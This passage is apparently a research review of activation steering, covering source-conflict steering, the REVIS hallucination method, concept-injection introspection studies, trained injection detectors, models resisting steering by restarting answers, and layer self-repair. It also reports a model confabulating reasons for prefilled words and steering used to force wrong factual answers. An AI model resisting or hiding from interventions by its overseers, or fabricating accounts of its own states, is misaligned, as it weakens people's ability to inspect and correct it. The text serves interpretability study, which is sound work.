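Steering toward the reliable source had weak and mixed effects. For image-text conflicts, the share of words at which the probe detected a conflict fell from 10% to 7% in R1-Onevision and from 10% to 6% in Ocean-R1, but rose from 3% to 4% in Llama-3.2V. For conflicts between memory and text, the share rose from 15% to 20% in R1-Onevision. Probe-guided decoding did better by this measure, cutting the share for image-text conflicts in R1-Onevision from 10% to 2%, but it chooses words using the same probe that detects the conflicts.

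In a more independent test, a language model checked each claim against the image, the text or general knowledge. Steering reliably reduced errors but rarely raised the share of claims that the target source definitely supported. The edit may have been too small to do more, since a vector of length 1 would be negligible when added to Gemma-3-27B's much longer residual stream vectors.

### Is it easier to push toward the source a model favours?

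Tang and colleagues conclude that strengthening a model's existing preference is far easier than reversing it. Interventions toward the image, or toward memory when the text was false, often helped, while those toward the opposite source mostly had little effect or made things worse.

The experiment does not test that conclusion, because the researchers chose the "forward" direction based on which source was reliable in their dataset, not on which source each model preferred. The model that denied the blue apples had followed its memory, so pushing it forward would mean pushing against its preference.

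The prompts also favoured the forward direction, toward the truth and the model's instructions. In the memory-text conflicts, they listed false reasons and instructed the model to answer from its own knowledge if those reasons were wrong. A published prompt for an image-text conflict instructs the model to prioritise the image. Two of the methods also favour this direction by design, since contrastive decoding amplifies the image's influence and probe-guided decoding avoids words that signal a conflict. The results therefore show that it is easier to push a model toward the truth and its instructions than away from both.

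SpARE comes closer to a proper test because Zhao and colleagues measured what the models did without steering. The models preferred the passage, and steering toward the passage produced a larger gain than steering toward memory. This result fits the claim, but it could also arise because the models did not know many of the answers they were supposed to remember. A cleaner experiment would use only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage, then compare steering of equal strength in both directions.

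On individual questions, a model's preference can be easy to reverse. Zhang and colleagues' main test used only questions where the model had chosen memory over the passage. Steering with key paths reversed 51% to 79% of those choices, while putting examples of following the passage into the prompt reversed only 8% to 23%.

### Separating the picture from language habits

Vision-language models often mention objects because they are typical of a scene, even when the picture doesn't show them. A steering vector that strengthens the picture's influence should reduce these hallucinations. This steering would favor the evidence over the model's expectations, unlike steering that adds an absent object to a caption.

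To find such a vector, *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a VLM the same accurate caption with and without the picture, and took the difference between the two runs' average activations at the end of the caption. Only the picture changed, so the difference should contain what it adds.

The researchers also built a second vector from runs without any picture, subtracting refusals such as "I don't see any image here" from captions with invented objects. This vector represents the habit of describing a likely scene without visual evidence. In the deeper layers, the picture's vector pointed in a similar direction, so it contained some of this habit too. A possible reason is that a picture supplies facts about the scene but also gives the model grounds to write a confident description, which the refusals lack. Amplifying the picture's vector would then amplify that confidence as well.

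To separate them, the researchers remove the part of the visual vector that lies along the language vector:

v′ = v − (v·p)p

Here v is the visual vector and p is the language vector scaled to length 1. If p is (1, 0) and v is (4, 3), their dot product is 4, and subtracting 4p from v leaves v′ = (0, 3). At α = 2, adding v would add 8 units of the language habit and 6 of visual information, while adding v′ would add only the 6 visual units.

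The subtraction removes only one direction, which Wu and colleagues estimated from 100 examples, so other language habits could remain in what they call a pure visual vector.

The full method, REVIS, also restricts steering to one layer, which the researchers choose using a separate set of images. At each word, it measures how well the activation aligns with the cleaned vector and adds the vector only if the alignment is unusually low.

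### How strong steering ends in collapse

The uncleaned vector helped at strengths below about 0.4, but results worsened quickly above 0.5. At about 0.7, the measured rate of invented objects fell to zero because the model had stopped describing the picture and instead repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing. Incoherent output can therefore score well on hallucination measures, so researchers also need to check the text itself.

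The cleaned vector could be used at higher strengths, and the researchers chose 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This may be partly because removing a component shortens a vector. If the similarity between v and p were 0.9, v′ would be only 0.44 times as long as v. Without rescaling, v′ at a strength of 1.6 would then change the stream as much as v does at 0.7. Wu and colleagues describe the similarity as high, so the two vectors should be compared at equal lengths before attributing the whole difference to the removal of language habits.

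Cleaning did not fully prevent collapse. When the researchers applied the vector at every word in LLaVA-1.5, the model began a normal description of a ribbon-cutting ceremony, then repeated the word "until" endlessly. For a picture of a girl playing tennis, moderate steering added details such as a yellow racquet and a white shirt, but at a strength of 1.5 the entire answer was "image.jpg)". The researchers speculate that the vector partly encodes the general idea of an image, and that at high strength this idea displaces the details of the particular image.

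### Fewer invented objects, or fewer objects?

POPE, a common test for object hallucination, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Half of the questions are about objects that are there. The other half are about absent objects, which come in three sets of increasing difficulty: random objects, common objects, and "adversarial" objects that often appear with something in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate.

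CHAIR checks free descriptions against a list of the objects in each picture and reports two rates:

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIR-I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Neither CHAIR rate counts the real objects that a caption leaves out, so a model could lower CHAIR-S by naming only the most obvious object in each picture.

POPE measures omissions in a sense, through recall, the share of visible objects that the model confirms. The table shows recall for the adversarial questions. The number of false yes answers can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall, because half the questions ask about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent.

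| Model | Visible objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9% → 86.4% | 5.7% → 10.8% | 31% → 25% | 8.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.2% → 84.1% | 7.5% → 9.8% | 30% → 26% | 7.5% → 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.2% → 83.2% | 11.8% → 16.2% | 54% → 30% | 15.8% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | – | – | 52% → 46% | 11.1% → 9.0% |

On direct questions, REVIS led the models to confirm more of the objects that were in the image, but also more that were absent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate of these false confirmations nearly doubled. Accuracy still rose because the gain on visible objects was larger. Steering apparently made the models more likely to say yes, in addition to any improvement in how well they used the image.

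Captions may show the opposite trade-off. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell by almost half, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed. This may be because the captions named fewer objects, which left fewer chances for an error.

The published CHAIR rates allow a rough estimate of how many objects each caption mentions. If every mention has the same independent chance of being invented, a caption with n mentions contains no invention with probability (1 − CHAIR-I)ⁿ. On that assumption, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned about 4.5 objects per caption before steering and 2.3 after, so its improvement could come largely from mentioning fewer objects. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the estimate falls from 4.4 to 3.3. For LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-32B it does not fall, so their lower CHAIR scores are more likely to reflect better descriptions. Real errors cluster,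 and the CHAIR test used only 100 pictures, so these estimates cannot show that any model omitted real objects.

Results on open-ended questions partly support that suspicion. On MM-Vet, a test that includes recognising and describing what a picture shows, Wu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5's recognition score fell from 41.9 to 36.1 under REVIS, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 65.7 to 67.9. Counting how many of the listed objects each caption mentions before and after steering would test the suspicion directly.

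## Injected concepts against the words in the prompt

A caption can omit much of a picture without being wrong, so it is weak evidence of how much of the picture a steered model has kept. Text allows a stricter check because an experimenter can ask the model to repeat it word for word. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models while injecting concepts unrelated to the text.

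### Repeating a sentence and naming a thought

Lindsey drew 50 random pairings of an everyday sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He built the vector for "bread" from a request to talk about bread, the same way the text vectors were built in the grey-image experiments, and added it in one layer, only at the positions that held the sentence. In separate runs with the same injection, the model had to either repeat the sentence or say what word it thought about while reading it. Neither prompt mentioned injections.

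A repetition counted as correct only if the answer contained the whole sentence. To score the thought, Lindsey gave another Claude model the answer and a list of ten words, including the injected word, and asked which word was most closely related to the answer. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. A pairing counted as a success only if the model passed both parts.

Every model did well above chance at its best layer and strength, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best. Lindsey plots the rates for this experiment and the next but doesn't give the numbers. Opus 4.1 got both parts right at intermediate strengths, in layers about two thirds of the way through the model. The Opus models did substantially worse when the prompt lacked the instruction "Answer immediately", so Lindsey treats the result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general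 it is.

The way transformers work makes the double success less surprising. A vector added two thirds of the way up doesn't change the sentence's activations in the layers below. When the model writes its answer, attention in those lower layers can copy "clock" from the unaltered activations, while attention in higher layers reads activations that contain "bread". Lindsey suggests this division as one explanation. Another is that the words and the concept occupy different directions in the same layers. Under either explanation, the sentence remains available to the model, and the request determines whether the model uses the sentence or the concept.

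A model can pass both parts without knowing that "bread" was injected. The question about a thought asks for an association, so a model that mistook "bread" for its own association with clocks would also pass. Running the two parts separately also avoids the competition between the visible object and the injected concept in the image experiments, where one answer had to cover both.

### A word the model did not choose

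A user can write the start of Claude's answer, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey again asked what word the model thought about while reading a sentence, but prefilled the answer, for example with "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident. They more often said they had meant it if Lindsey had injected the matching concept at the sentence's tokens, before the prefilled word.

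He compared this with runs without an injection and runs with an unrelated concept injected at the same positions. Each model's score is how far the matching concept reduced the share of disavowals, measured against whichever comparison had fewer. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many other models scored above zero. But the score comes from the best combination of layer and strength, and with only 50 pairings, the best of many settings can easily beat the comparison runs by luck. The effect in Opus 4.1 is more convincing because it appears across a range of layers, centred slightly past the middle of the model.

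The scoring favors acceptance, because an answer that first claims the word as the model's own and then backs away does not count as a disavowal. In one published example, Opus 4.1 made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, then retracted it as too strange. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that reasoning models can even mistake an injected topic for the user's request and explain away the written one.

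### Which record the model consults

A model could judge whether it meant a word by rereading the text and working out again what it would have said. It could also use what it computed when it first read the sentence, which later positions can access through attention.

The text was identical in all of Lindsey's conditions, so a model that relied only on the words would have called "bread" an accident equally often with and without the injection. Since injecting the matching concept changed the answer, the model must have drawn on its stored activations. Injecting the concept later, at the question about whether the word was an accident, did not have a similar effect. The concept therefore has to be present in the activations from before the word, not just active while the model answers.

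It is less certain what that record represents. Lindsey describes it as the model's earlier intention, meaning its prediction of what it was about to say. That is plausible, because he took the vectors from a point where the model was about to talk about the concept. But he added them to the sentence, so the record may instead represent the sentence as having something to do with bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence under the injection, so the exact words were still available to it. But the model could have copied them from lower layers even if the injection had changed how higher layers represented the sentence's meaning.

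Injection worked best just over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. Injecting two thirds of the way through, which worked best for naming injected thoughts, had no effect here. A plan to say a particular word would more likely sit in late layers, so the result fits a change in how the model read the sentence at least as well as it fits a plan to say the word. Injecting the concept only at the last position before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, would distinguish between the two explanations.

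The acceptance may also depend on the question having no right answer, since any word can come to mind when someone reads about a clock. When a picture determined the right answer, Gemma-3-27B almost never accepted a wrong answer as intended, even after the matching concept was injected.

### When the prompt names the wrong concept

The text in Lindsey's experiments never made a claim about the injection. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) injected one concept while the prompt suggested another. They had trained these models to detect injections, so the results show what a model can learn to do rather than what it does by default.

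Researchers trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether a concept had been injected at the last position of the prompt, and which one. Before training, Gemma 2 9B never detected an injection. Afterwards, it detected 90.8% of injections of concepts it had not been trained on, named the concept in 78.2% of cases, and gave no false positives when nothing was injected. The researchers then ran three controls on this model.

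| What the model faced | Correct answer | Correct | False alarm or wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random vector as long as a concept vector | No injection | 94% | 6% |
| Concept A injected, while the prompt claims that the researcher is injecting B | A | 89% | 11% |
| Concept A injected, while the system prompt sets B as the topic | A | 70% | 0% |

In the second control, for example, the prompt might announce a thought about joy when the vector stood for fear. The model usually followed the vector, but it had been trained on such conflicts. A quarter of its detection training examples combined an injected concept with a prompt that suggested a different one, and another eighth used random vectors. The researchers do not list text priming, their term for setting a topic in the system prompt, among the training conditions.

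Rivera and Africa write that priming can mislead the model, but if the model never named the wrong concept, as the last column suggests, it probably failed to report any injection in the other 30% of trials. Their appendix supports this reading because it calls the 70% at α = 2 a detection rate, whereas the main text calls it identification. Without priming, detection at that strength was 94%. With priming, detection rose from 70% at α = 2 to 84% at α = 16, so a stronger injection partly overcame the text. The appendix also says the suppression grows with strength, which contradicts these figures.

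The words in the prompt therefore seem to have hidden the injected concept without replacing it. A visible object had much the same effect on Gemma-3-27B's reports of injected thoughts.

Detecting the injection did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. Part of the gap arises because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, and an incoherent answer cannot be the targeted wrong one. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense.

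### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 answered yes and then named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the production models he tested reported an injection in 100 trials without one. One possible interpretation is that the model finds the concept in its own activations and reports it.

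Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept are separate processes. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9%, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If detecting an injection gave the model access to its content, the wrong guesses should at least resemble the injected concept.

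In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept into the text. Lindsey's prompt contains an earlier turn in which the model acknowledges the set-up with "Ok". They replaced "Ok" with the concept itself, for example "Bread", and then injected either the same concept or nothing. Without an injection, the word never led either model to report one. With an injection, the word improved the models' naming of the concept more than their detection of the injection. In Qwen, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

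Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual, and that steering then makes the right word more likely as they write. This fits the timing of Qwen's guesses, since wrong ones came about 12 words into the answer and correct ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before. It mentioned the concept much less often for injections from layer 50 onwards, but stopping made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. Detection peaked at layer 30, so the model did not need continued steering to produce the word at the layer where it was best at noticing injections.

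Even the detection is unreliable. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the layers where it said yes more often about itself, it still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still accept that some of those reports reflect real detection.

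### Telling an injection from a prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise two objections to claims of introspection, and only one of them concerns injected thoughts.

The other objection is that a model may answer questions about its internal state by using cues in its input. Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which a prompt contradicted something the model knew, such as by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict, from labelled examples, how strongly its own activations represented the true or the false answer. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on this task, giving them only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later layers. The classifiers matched or beat the models. For the true answer, a classifier scored 57% where Gemma-3-27B had scored 48%.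 A correct answer in this test is therefore not evidence that the model examined its own activations.

This objection does not apply to Lindsey's experiments, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept this for the detection task, but they object that Lindsey compared injections only with undisturbed runs, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt emphasized a concept with a long series of lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injected thought when they could answer only yes or no.

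| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Concept pushed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma-3-27B reported an injection more than four times as often when a concept came from the prompt as when it came from a vector. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections with very few false alarms, but they also labelled prompts that supplied the concept as injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports no false alarms across diverse prompts, but a prompt evidently can cause them if it emphasizes a concept strongly enough.

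Singh and colleagues attribute the yes answers to a general sensitivity to irregularity, but the model may also be following instructions. Their prompt also instructs it to bring up the concept in every response, and the task asks it to name a concept only if it reports an injection, so saying yes is the easiest way to comply. Lindsey had considered the same problem for steering, since a vector for "bread" might lead the model to say yes just so that it could say the word. He changed the prompt so that a model that answered no could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. Singh and colleagues' condition needs the same change to test whether instruction-following explains the yes answers.

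A three-option version of the task partly avoids the problem, because the model names a concept whether it reports an injection or a manipulated prompt. With one wording of this task, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as manipulated prompts. It labelled 17% of manipulated prompts as injections, but this rate was lower mainly because it missed more manipulated prompts than injections. Among the trials it flagged as either, it chose "injection" for 52% of the real injections and 38% of the manipulated prompts, so it could distinguish the two only weakly, if at all.

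The comparison may be especially hard in these models. Singh and colleagues searched many layers and got the most correct answers when they injected the concept in layers 2 to 8, far earlier than Lindsey did. The residual stream in those layers still mostly represents the words of the prompt, so a concept vector may act much like an extra word.

### What the objections leave standing

Neither Lederman and Mahowald nor Singh and colleagues repeated the sentence experiment or the prefill experiment, so how far their objections apply to these experiments depends on the designs.

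Continued steering does not easily explain the results of the sentence experiment. Lindsey injected the concept only while the model read the sentence, and limited the answer to five tokens. The models still named the concept well above chance, so its content reached the answer without further steering and with few words in which to build up. This does not refute Lederman and Mahowald, because Lindsey asked the models to name a word, not to report an anomaly. A model may be able to use a concept's content even if its sense of a disturbance contains no information about that content.

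In the prefill experiment, injecting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than injecting an unrelated one. Generic disturbance does not explain this difference, since both injections disturb the model. Cues in the text cannot explain it either, since the text did not change. The stored activations therefore influenced the answer through their content.

Saying that the model represents its own earlier state as such goes a step further. Lindsey suggests that attention heads may compare the supplied word with what the model had computed before it. This comparison would be useful for ordinary text prediction and need not involve any representation of the model itself. Singh and colleagues illustrate the general point with a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the residual stream exceeds a certain length. The rule's reports could be reliable even though it doesn't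 monitor the model's state as a state.

The objections most weaken the 20% detection result. The injection caused the reports, and Lindsey showed that the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But his design cannot show that the model recognised a change to its activations rather than just an unusual situation. The open models that Singh and colleagues tested did poorly when they had to tell the two apart.

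Part of this criticism does not apply to the trained models. Gemma 2 9B's detector caught 64% to 96% of injections when the vector pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training, and at most 9% when it did not. All the vectors were equally long, so the detector was not responding to just any disturbance. It could also name most concepts it had never trained on, so the activations contain enough information to identify an injected concept. Singh and colleagues reply that such training may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing one that the model already had.

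## Steering a model off the question it was asked

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave models an ordinary request, steered them towards an unrelated topic, and looked for answers that returned to the request unprompted. The evidence that the steering contradicts is the request itself, which stays in the prompt. In the experiments on injected thoughts, by contrast, researchers asked models directly whether something had been injected.

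In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the direction of an SAE latent for lists of human body positions was added to its activations. The model began by saying that the method depends on the position of the body. For the standing position, it told the reader to lean forward with eyes closed and count each "ting" or "zap", claiming that the number of positions felt is proportional to the probability of the event. After giving a similar method for sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised for methods that were not real, and explained how to count possible outcomes.

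The steering stayed on throughout, and the second explanation still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends. McKenzie and colleagues count the reference as a remaining effect of the steering. Snell's law has no obvious link to body positions, so the reference may reflect a general disturbance more than the injected concept. An automated judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

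The researchers call this recovery endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

### Setting the strength and counting recoveries

The 38 requests ranged from adding fractions to folding a fitted sheet. Without steering, the five models averaged 88 to 92 points on them. For each request, the researchers excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer, since these might be relevant to the request. Where the latents had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because a drift towards Hawaiian travel itineraries is easier to recognise than one towards diplomatic refusals. They then picked at random from the rest.

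Latents need different steering strengths, so a single strength would barely affect some answers and turn others into gibberish. For each latent, the researchers therefore searched for the strength at which the model's first attempt scored 30 points on average. They added the latent's direction at that strength at every token the model generated.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts and scored them. It started a new attempt only where the model explicitly said it was starting over, for example with "Let me try again". The ESR rate is the share of all answers that contain more than one attempt and in which the last attempt scores higher than the first, by any margin.

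Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and had an ESR rate of 3.8%, so about 96% of its steered answers did not visibly recover. The four smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and had ESR rates below 1%.

Some of those answers never went off topic, so the model had nothing to correct. Scores were usually either high or very low, so an average near 30 reflects a mix of intact and derailed answers. If intact answers scored 90 and derailed ones 0, the 70B model's average of 26 would mean that about 29% of its answers stayed on topic. The ESR rate among the rest would then still be low, at about 5%.

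Other answers may have gradually returned to the question without an explicit correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried using a judge to detect these recoveries, but the answers it rated highest averaged 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and only 3.3 from a human. They dropped the judge, so nobody knows how common such recoveries are.

The visible kind does not depend on the choice of judge or on SAEs. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest. Its ESR rate was 3.6% with vectors built from random Wikipedia articles instead of SAE latents, although that figure comes from only 278 answers.

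### A narrow range of strengths

McKenzie and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B at ten steering strengths, from well below the usual threshold to well above it. Restarts (2.7% of answers) and the ESR rate (1.0%) both peaked slightly below the threshold. Weaker steering left the model little to correct. Above the threshold, the output became repetitive and recoveries became rarer. Strongly steered VLMs similarly lose coherence.

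These rates are lower than in the main experiment because the researchers did not adjust the steering strength for each latent. With about 226 answers at each strength, 2.7% is only six answers and 1.0% is two, so the sweep is stronger evidence that the rate rises and then falls than it is of exactly where the rate peaks.

### What sets off a restart

None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, which shows that steering leads to restarts. The model may be detecting a disturbance in its activations, or it may be reading its own text about zaps and standing positions, which plainly does not answer a question about probability. The unsteered answers were already on topic, so they don't show which explanation is right.

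To test whether off-topic text alone can cause a restart, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0% of cases with the shortest openings and in 11.3% to 13.5% with longer ones. It had no injected vector to detect, so the off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, though a steered model could also have an internal signal. Lindsey's prefill experiment had the opposite result because it changed only the injection, not the text.

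McKenzie and colleagues report that steered runs on the same prompts restarted less often, in 2% to 3% of cases. This comparison is loose because it left out prompts on which the steered model had restarted early, and the researchers kept only rough totals for it. In the main experiment, the steered model restarted about as often as the unsteered one did after a 500-character opening.

The gap in quality is much larger. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Steering seems to harm the second attempt more than it affects whether the model makes one.

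The unsteered model rarely restarted, even though the text in front of it was nonsense. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found that 14 open models similarly tended not to correct errors in their own answers. Tsui placed the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, accuracy was 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap.

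Tsui attributes models' tendency not to correct themselves to their training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large datasets written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170. A model that keeps writing about body positions may therefore have all the information it needs to correct itself but not start doing so. Adding "Wait" to steered answers would show how often this is why models fail to recover.

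### Staying on topic after the restart

After a restart, the model keeps writing about probability even though the vector still pushes it towards body positions. The new text alone may explain this, because each sentence about probability makes another one more likely.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recovered answers. They generated on-topic passages of the same length without steering, then compared what the steered model wrote after them with the recovered text. A separate judge scored relevance, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

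| Text scored, with steering on | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no on-topic passage before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an unsteered on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own recovery was about 46 points above the baseline, so simply continuing on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

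McKenzie and colleagues suggest three explanations for the other half. The wording of the correction may be especially effective context because "these methods are not real" rejects the injected topic, unlike a neutral passage about probability. The act of correcting may also engage internal mechanisms that keep the answer on topic. Finally, the model may use the disturbance to identify which direction to suppress.

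Selection could also explain the gap. An answer counts as ESR only if its last attempt improved, but the continuations of the neutral passages were not filtered this way. Suppose half of all steered continuations stay on topic and score 55, and the other half score 5. All of them together average 30, but the successes alone average 55. A gap of this size could therefore appear even if the restart had no special effect. A fairer test would stop each answer just after "Wait, I made a mistake!", generate many steered continuations from there, and score all of them.

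### Switching off 26 latents

To look for internal causes, the researchers paired unsteered answers with their own questions and then with the wrong ones. A search tool returned 26 latents whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. The researchers set these latents to zero while steering Llama-3.3-70B. As a control, they did the same to random latents that were active about as often and as strongly. They also ran the model with an instruction to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

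| Condition, all with steering | Answers with a restart | ESR rate | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 selected latents off | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random latents off | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The selected latents evidently contribute to restarts, since switching off random latents did not reduce restarts. But three-quarters of the restarts remained after the selected latents were switched off, and their role is unclear. Only 14 of the 26 were significantly more active in off-topic text. The labels of several others refer to realising a mistake or needing to correct something. Because the judge counts only explicit restarts, switching these off might remove phrases such as "wait, that's not right" without affecting whether the model detects that it has gone off topic.

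A test on 20 new prompts adds little evidence. The paper reports that switching off latents cut the ESR rate by 30% to 45%, but with the full set of 26 switched off, the published rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a cut of 24%. With about 239 answers per condition, that is a fall from twelve recoveries to nine. Switching off only the latents that were more active off topic left eight recoveries, and switching off only the others left seven. McKenzie and colleagues had expected only the latents that were more active off topic to matter, and they do not go as far as calling the 26 latents a monitoring circuit.

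### Prompting and training a model to restart

Instructing the model to watch for drift made restarts four times as common. The first attempts were no better, though, and still only about half of the restarts improved the answer. McKenzie and colleagues infer that the instruction strengthens monitoring circuits the model already has. But the instruction would also help a model that merely rereads its text, so the result fits both explanations.

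Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that begin off topic, such as an explanation of fractions that opens with Roman aqueducts, then admit the error and address the question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic, and recalibrated the steering afterwards. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. The training used the same 38 questions as the test, so unfamiliar questions cannot explain the lack of improvement. However, the model was not steered during training, and it may need practice at answering under steering.

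Even so, a model evidently doesn't have to be large to restart often. McKenzie and colleagues report that the ESR rate of this small model rose from 0.4% to as much as 18.3%, well above the 70B model's 3.8%. Tsui likewise reduced the reluctance to self-correct by 76% with just 5,306 examples of corrections.

Training a model to report injections does not have this benefit. Rivera and Africa's trained detectors became easier to steer. They suggest that the signal behind the report does not influence the rest of what the model writes. When a model visibly restarts, the correction influences what it writes next because it becomes part of the text the model continues.

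### Compensation that leaves no trace in the text

Later layers can also offset an intervention before the model writes anything. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the right word, "baseball". Some late feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, normally lower the score of the most likely word. After the replacement, they lowered it less.

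In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the replacement alone would have lowered the logit of "baseball" by 10, the final loss would be about 3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such repair across model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied in extent.

Unlike those experiments, which removed something the model had computed, steering adds something new. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, they found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even with no intervention. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly.

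They describe the response with a simple approximation. If a vector Δ enters the residual stream and the next layer responds by adding λΔ, what remains is:

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

A λ of −1 cancels the vector completely, and a λ of 0.5 makes it half again as large. Where layers corrected each other, the λ values measured for the main directions of the previous layer's output clustered around −1 and 0.5. The next layer therefore cancels some directions and strengthens others.

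Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs large strengths because the vector has to exceed what the next layer can cancel. They did not inject any concepts, so this is still a conjecture. It is also unclear whether the cancellation depends on evidence. If a layer cancels a direction regardless of what the user asked, it will weaken a vector for body positions as much in an answer about yoga as in one about probability. They propose instead that each layer writes several candidate features and the next one uses the context to remove those that don't fit. One test would be to inject the same vector under a request it fits and one it doesn't, then compare how much of it remains after the next layer.

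### Are larger models harder to steer?

McKenzie and colleagues connect their result with Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, who found that steering had less effect on larger models. Ali and colleagues steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 towards or away from refusing harmful requests and measured how much the choice between two answers changed. They summarise the largest effect y in a model with x billion parameters as:

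y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.208 for 7B, 0.091 for 13B and 0.081 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7B and 13B. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three points closely whatever the true relationship is. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters, but did not test this.

Results from other studies conflict on how model size affects steering. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a score that combines success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons and the larger one in 2. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in Pythia models. From 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the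 number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average effect more than tripled.

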